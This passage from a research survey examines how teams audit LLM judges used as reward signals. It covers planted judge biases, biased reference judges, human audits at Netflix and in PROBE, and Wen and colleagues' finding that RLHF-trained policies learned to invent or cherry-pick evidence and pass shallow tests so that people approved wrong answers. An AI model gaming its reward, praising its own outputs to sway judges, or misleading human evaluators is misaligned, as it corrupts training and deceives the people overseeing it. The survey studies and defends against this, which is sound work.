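Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and tested whether a language model could tell from training logs when exploitation began. Because they knew the biases, they could calculate a reference starting point for each run, defined as the step by which the planted bonus had clearly raised the reward and the exploit had become common among high-scoring outputs.

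Their detection agent, a language model with tools for reading files and running calculations, had access to the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores but not the planted bias. It compared early and late outputs and proposed an explanation for what had changed. It then measured how common that feature was at different steps, narrowing the search to the point where it rose sharply. In six runs with exploitation, its estimates of that point were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined three outputs at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

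The main comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The planted exploits also left visible patterns, such as particular words or self-praise. The ordinary arithmetic mistakes that fooled the judges in Wang's GSM8K experiments would probably be much harder to find in a log.

### Whether a biased reference can create or hide a trend

A reference judge also has biases, so a team has to check whether they could explain a divergence between its scores and the training judge's. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed bias could not explain such a divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, score Qwen's answers every 20 steps. The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

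On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. By step 600, the stronger judge's score on science questions had fallen more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues rely on the two scores moving in opposite directions. They do not interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may simply be stricter. Their argument is correct if the reference judge's bias adds or subtracts the same amount for every answer, since that shifts its whole curve up or down without changing the curve's direction.

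When judges accept or reject each answer, the gap between the training judge's score and the reference's can widen without any exploitation, even if both judges' error rates stay constant. Suppose the training judge has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5%, while the stricter reference has rates of 5% and 40%. If the policy improves from 30% to 60% good outputs, then by the earlier formula for the judge score, the training judge's score rises from 42.5% to 65% and the reference's from 21.5% to 38%, so the gap widens from 21 to 27 points. However, the two scores cannot move in opposite directions while error rates are constant, because the score of any judge that is better than chance then rises and falls with the share of good outputs.

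The argument fails when a judge's bias depends on the kind of answer. Suppose training increases the share of long answers from 10% to 90% while both judges stay the same. In every case below, people and both judges accept 60% of short answers.

| Case | Long answers accepted by training judge / reference / people | Training judge's score | Reference's score | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
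| Training judge overrates long answers | 80% / 40% / 40% | 62% → 78% | 58% → 42% | 58% → 42% |
| Reference underrates long answers | 80% / 40% / 80% | 62% → 78% | 58% → 42% | 62% → 78% |
| Both judges overrate long answers | 80% / 80% / 40% | 62% → 78% | 62% → 78% | 58% → 42% |

If answers get longer during training and the reference judge underrates long answers, its scores will diverge from the training judge's just as they would if the policy were exploiting the training judge. If both judges overrate long answers, their scores will rise together while human approval falls. A reference judge with fixed preferences can therefore create a false trend or hide a real one, and only human labels can show which has happened.

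Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a bias that varies with the policy's outputs, so they looked for other evidence. Late in training, every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. This makes it much more likely that quality really fell than that the reference was just too strict.

Their remedy, which omits a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, also reduced the decline. With about half the criteria omitted, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. Each figure comes from one run.

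### When other judges make the same mistakes

A reference judge related to the training judge is more likely to share its errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the training judge was Doubao-mini. Scores from a second Doubao model also showed that the trained policy did worse on the physicians' consensus criteria, but by less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores did. The second Doubao model accepted an answer that DeepSeek rejected on about a quarter of those criteria before training and nearly half after. The researchers conclude that a judge more closely related to the training judge understates the damage.

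That is the most likely explanation, but DeepSeek could also have been too harsh on the trained policy's answers, which were four times as long as the untrained model's. On other models' answers, DeepSeek agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). It did clearly worse on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

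Judges from different families can still disagree. When the researchers compared trained and untrained science models without a rubric, DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. In medicine, both usually chose the untrained model, DeepSeek in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. Teams should record each judge's verdicts separately, because averaging the two science figures would suggest a near-tie and hide the disagreement.

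Agreement between unrelated judges can be misleading too. Zhou's panel from three model families accepted a growing share of wrong mathematics answers as the policy trained. Wang, Hao and colleagues found a similar problem with a policy that had learned to praise its own answers. On IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow instructions, it scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, it scored slightly higher than the unbiased policy, 10.5% against 8.5%, so that judge's scores did not reflect the loss seen on IFBench. The researchers suggest that the self-praise may have matched the judge's preferences.

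*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that an outside judge can fail to expose exploitation. A policy trained against one judge learned to write outputs that other judges also rated highly, even though it was never trained against them. A reference panel with the same weakness would have shown steady improvement, as in the last row of the table above.

### When a panel can replace people

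A panel of models can replace people when a false alarm would do little harm. If the training judge's score rises while scores from models in several families fall, and the outputs show an obvious fault such as empty lists, a team can pause training or return to an earlier checkpoint without waiting for human labels. A panel is also good enough to show that a weaker judge is making mistakes that stronger models avoid, and to choose which checkpoints people should examine first.

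The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Before relying on it, a team should have people check the panel's judgements of the current policy's outputs. This is especially important if a panel model is related to the training judge, if the training judge matches people about as well as the panel does, or if the panel models disagree. Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by panel score also favours outputs that the panel overrates, even though the panel never supplies a reward.

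An audit of the panel should include credits that it accepts as well as those it rejects. Suppose the training judge newly credits 1,000 criteria of equal weight, and the panel rejects 400 and accepts 600. People check 100 from each group. They agree with 90 of the rejections but also reject 20 of the credits that the panel accepted. Weighting each group by its size gives

share of incorrect credits = 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 20% = 48%

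At a later checkpoint, the panel again rejects 40% of new credits, and people again agree with 90 out of 100 rejections. But they now reject 40 of the 100 credits that the panel accepted:

share of incorrect credits = 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 40% = 60%

The panel's exploitation rate has stayed at 40% while the true share of incorrect credits has risen by 12 points. People who checked only the panel's rejections would have missed the increase.

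In some of the human checks, people should also compare whole answers without the rubric, because people who mark the same criteria as the panel can miss the same faults in the rubric.

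## Human audits of judges in practice

Netflix had people check a judge every week while the judge was deciding which recommendation explanations customers could see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, usually by comparing it with something the viewer has watched. A judge checks each explanation against three required criteria. If the judge rejects an explanation, the writing model receives the reason and can revise up to three times. The system drops explanations that still fail.

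The writing model isn't trained on the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't learn to exploit the judge. But repeated attempts still select for the judge's errors to a small degree. If the judge accepted 10% of bad explanations and each attempt were independent, a model that wrote only bad explanations would get one accepted within four attempts 34% of the time.

### An acceptance band set by the raters

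In each week of a five-week trial, the team drew about 300 explanations. The sample covered explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or finally rejected, in the same proportions every week, and it favoured newer titles. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority on the same items. It measured how many bad explanations they rejected, how many good ones they accepted, and how often the judge rejected a bad explanation for the same reason as people. The judge passed if, on every measure,

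judge's score ≥ mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters reject 96%, 92% and 88% of the bad explanations. Their mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to reject at least 84%.

Unlike a fixed threshold, the band allows for hard samples. Kong and colleagues attribute this to raters disagreeing more on hard items, which widens the band. That is only partly right, because the standard deviation measures how much the raters' scores differ, not how often they disagree about items. If each of the three raters dissents from the majority on a different 15% of items, all three score 85% and the standard deviation is zero. The bar still drops, but only because the mean is lower.

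One careless rater can lower the passing score much further. If the raters scored 95%, 94% and 75%, the judge would pass with about 65%. A team that uses such a band should therefore check each rater's score and set a minimum that the judge must always reach.

The band is also slightly unfair to the judge, because each rater helps decide the majority label. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, each matches the majority on 91% of items, while an equally accurate judge matches it on 88%. Comparing both the judge and each rater with only the other raters' labels would remove the raters' advantage.

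The judge stayed inside the band every week, including on new titles, so the automatic procedure for re-tuning it never ran during the trial. Kong and colleagues do not give the weekly scores, so readers cannot tell whether the judge moved towards the edge of the band.

The people reviewing the samples still found recurring faults. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently the model had phrased them. Some compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. Judge–human agreement is a poor way to detect such faults. If 6 of 300 explanations concern stand-up comedy, getting all 6 wrong lowers the judge's agreement by only two percentage points. If an explanation meets all the criteria but is confusing, the judge and the raters can both correctly pass it.

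Netflix's writing experts responded by revising the guidelines, which both the raters and the judge follow. This corrects both at once, but agreement after a revision measures something different from agreement before it. The same review would be useful in a training loop, where raters could note any problem the criteria do not cover.

### A judge audited after it had supplied rewards

*PROBE* shows what can happen when humans check a judge late. The researchers trained a small model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking any of 20 rules. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and a language-model judge helped check the other four. Each violation the judge reported added to the training reward. The researchers had tested the judge only for consistency, and it repeated more than 90% of its labels on 50 conversations.

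Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases involving those four rules. They agreed on 207, which gives this comparison with the judge:

| | People saw a violation | People saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge reported none | 4 | 44 |

The judge reported violations in 77% of cases, while people saw them in 20%. It reported a violation in 121 of the 165 cases without one (73%), and these reports are false positives in a loop that rewards violations. None of its reports were correct on the rule that the assistant must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking.

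One of the trained models seems to have exploited this error. Over successive checkpoints of a GRPO run, the judge's reports of missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for booking changes made without confirmation found none. These reports did not increase in a DPO run.

To correct their results, the researchers replaced the judge with programmed checks on all four rules and re-scored the trained models. The best models had provoked violations of 12 of the 20 rules by the original count and 11 by the new one, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The change was small partly because a rule counts after a single violation, even if many other reported violations of it were false. The researchers acknowledge that the programmed checks may miss violations that depend on meaning.

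Re-scoring corrected the reported results, but the models had already learned from the false reports. A small check before training might have prevented this. If the judge was as inaccurate then as in the later study, people checking 20 of its reported violations would have confirmed only about five.

### High agreement on easy comparisons

Human audits can also overstate how good a judge is for training. In *DAGent* (2026), three volunteers labelled 150 answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.95. But the judge had a reference answer for each question, so it mainly had to decide whether two answers matched. The result provides little evidence about judges that have to interpret a rule or assess quality without a reference.

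A blind audit in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared answers from a trained policy and an untrained model on 100 science questions. People preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the untrained model on 6, and were undecided on the rest. This is good evidence that training helped. GPT-4o, the reference judge, also had a preference on 72 of the 78 questions where people had one, and it agreed with them on 69.

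That agreement is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. People preferred the untrained model on at most 6 of those 72 questions, so a judge that always chose the trained policy would have matched them on at least 66. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would test the judge on harder choices, closer to the ones it makes during training.

### What pooling over training steps hides

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, such as smoking to stay thin. One judge predicted how satisfied each user would be and supplied the reward. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored how far the responses exploited the users, so the researchers could track this during training.

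The three researchers rated 150 responses, 50 from each of three settings, without knowing which model or training step had produced them. They compared each rater with the average of the other two, then did the same for the tracking judge. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the human raters, so by this measure the judge agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

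The audit's sample pooled responses from 300 training steps, and responses from after step 210 were three times as likely to be included. If the available responses were evenly spread across training, about 56% of the sample came from after step 210. A judge that matched people on 90% of earlier responses and 70% of later ones would then score 79% overall, the same as a judge that matched them on 79% throughout. The audit also had only about four or five responses per model in each setting, too few to show a trend for any one model.

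Pooling can also raise alpha, because it is easier to agree about a mixture of very mild and very harmful responses. The judge's alpha was only 0.640 in the advice setting and 0.680 in the therapy setting, and Eshuijs and colleagues note that combining the settings widens the spread of scores. Combining training steps could have the same effect. If responses become more harmful over time, a judge may separate early responses from late ones well but still be poor at ranking responses within a single step, and the training update depends on that ranking.

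The judge also rated responses in the advice setting less harmful than people did, at 2.5 against 3.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that a constant difference would cancel out, because their main measure compares responses to two groups of users. However, 142 of the 150 audited responses were to users from one group, so the audit can't establish that the difference was the same for both.

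The researchers checked the judge that supplied the reward only against a second language model, not against people, and agreement was low. The audit therefore supports their measurements of harm but provides no evidence about the training signal. Without collecting new ratings, they could divide the existing 150 into early and late training steps, which might reveal a large decline in the tracking judge's agreement with people.

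### Expert feedback between rounds

An audit can also supply data for improving the judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a policy against a weak judge, collected expert critiques of the policy's newest outputs, updated the judge and resumed training. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and judged them, while Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert.

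The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. The maximum possible improvement was the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points out of 100 for stories.

| How the judge was updated | Expert-graded stories | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | Used only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| New rubric in the prompt | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
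| Fine-tuning, smallest budget | 3,000 at first, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest budget | 20,000 at first, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

In the rubric version, the expert graded 100 new stories after every 50 training steps, and a clear fall in its scores triggered an update. Writing a rubric took only 10 graded stories. Ye and Benton used most of the grading budget to check for exploitation and to choose between candidate rubrics, which they compared on 800 stories.

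The correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's fell during training, and fine-tuning on new critiques raised it again. Even when the correlation was positive, the expert's scores sometimes fell. Measuring the correlation cleanly took around a thousand graded outputs, but each routine check used only 100.

The experiment also directly supports testing judges on fresh outputs. Ye and Benton took the judges from three successive updates and used each to train a new policy from the start. All three judges had similar correlations with the expert on outputs close to the starting policy's, so a fixed gold set from that policy would not have distinguished them. After several hundred training steps, the later judges matched the expert better, and only the policies trained with them achieved the full gain.

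A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores became exploitable within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on the same number of full written critiques took much longer to become exploitable. Selecting the outputs on which the judge and expert disagreed most was no better than selecting at random for writing prompts.

The results for rubrics did not carry over to a stronger policy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans, new rubrics achieved about 35% of the possible gain, compared with 39% for the original judge. Fine-tuning on 3,000 initial critiques and 1,500 more per update achieved the full gain. Each method had only one or two runs, and real experts would probably be less consistent than a single model. At ten minutes per story, experts would also take 500 hours to write 3,000 critiques.

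### Agreement figures from laboratories

A useful public record would show, for every round, how well the judge that supplied the training signal agreed with humans on fresh outputs. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic came close in 2022, reporting figures for outputs from three successive stages. The health-coaching study covers four rounds but has only 20 pairs in each.

It is unclear whether the largest laboratories publish judge–human agreement by round for their current models. These figures would be especially informative for models that grade their own outputs, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. To interpret them, readers would also need to know the number of labels, how the laboratory chose the outputs, and how much humans agreed with each other on the same items.

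### When persuasive outputs mislead people

Even a complete record of agreement would be misleading if the labellers were wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward modelled on human judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong outputs more convincing. They hired 35 people to assess answers about long stories, with up to three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience assessed computer programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups assessed outputs from before and after training for 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

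The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task, one based on general chat preferences and one on human assessments of similar answers. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Human false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
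| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, so discarding low-confidence labels would not have solved the problem.

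In the programming experiment, the flawed reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, while the true standard was whether it passed all of them, 34 on average. Human verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the flawed reward but only 0.49 with the true standard, so an audit that relied on these verdicts would have rated the flawed reward as the better judge.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) that much of the effect may come from serious faults in the training set-up. During training, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the policy often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but could hardly reward correct answers.

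They repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a policy that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. The policy's accuracy then rose with the reward. When they shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older policy or its prompt probably contributed. They did not rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions.

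Wen replied that many training frameworks shorten long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check it. Some judges do see incomplete evidence, such as those in *OSReward*, which saw only the last five screenshots of a task. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning these limits, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

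The criticism does not undermine the human results in the same way, because the assessors had the full passage and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training produces such misleading outputs. If a policy does produce them, the study is still evidence that people under time pressure accept many of them.

### Experts, time and checkable evidence

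Experience and motivation alone are unlikely to be enough for a reliable audit. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew how to program, could run the code and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts, but they wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, most of them simple. Specialists may know better where to look for errors, but they still need enough time to check.

More time probably helps labellers. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. They also answered the questions themselves instead of assessing a persuasive argument for one answer. Audits could ask labellers to write down their own answer before they see the policy's. A similar instruction almost eliminated false positives for Zhou's judge, though that judge was a model checking mathematics.

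Fifteen hours is enough for 300 quick labels at three minutes each, or 30 careful ones at half an hour each. A team could collect quick labels for the whole audit and careful ones for a random part of it, then track how often the quick labellers accept outputs that the careful ones reject. Detecting a rise in that rate from 41% to 65% would take about 64 wrong outputs per round, by the earlier sample-size formula. That is at least 32 hours of careful checking, so this comparison may be practical only every few rounds.

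Automatic detection of misleading outputs is not yet a substitute for human audits. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs in their study.

Evidence that a program can check is more promising where the task allows it. Labellers can assess code much better if they see the results of a large set of tests that someone else wrote. For answers about a document, developers can require the policy to quote its evidence and have a program search the document for each quotation. That would expose invented quotations, but a person would still have to read the surrounding passage to check whether a real quotation supports the answer.
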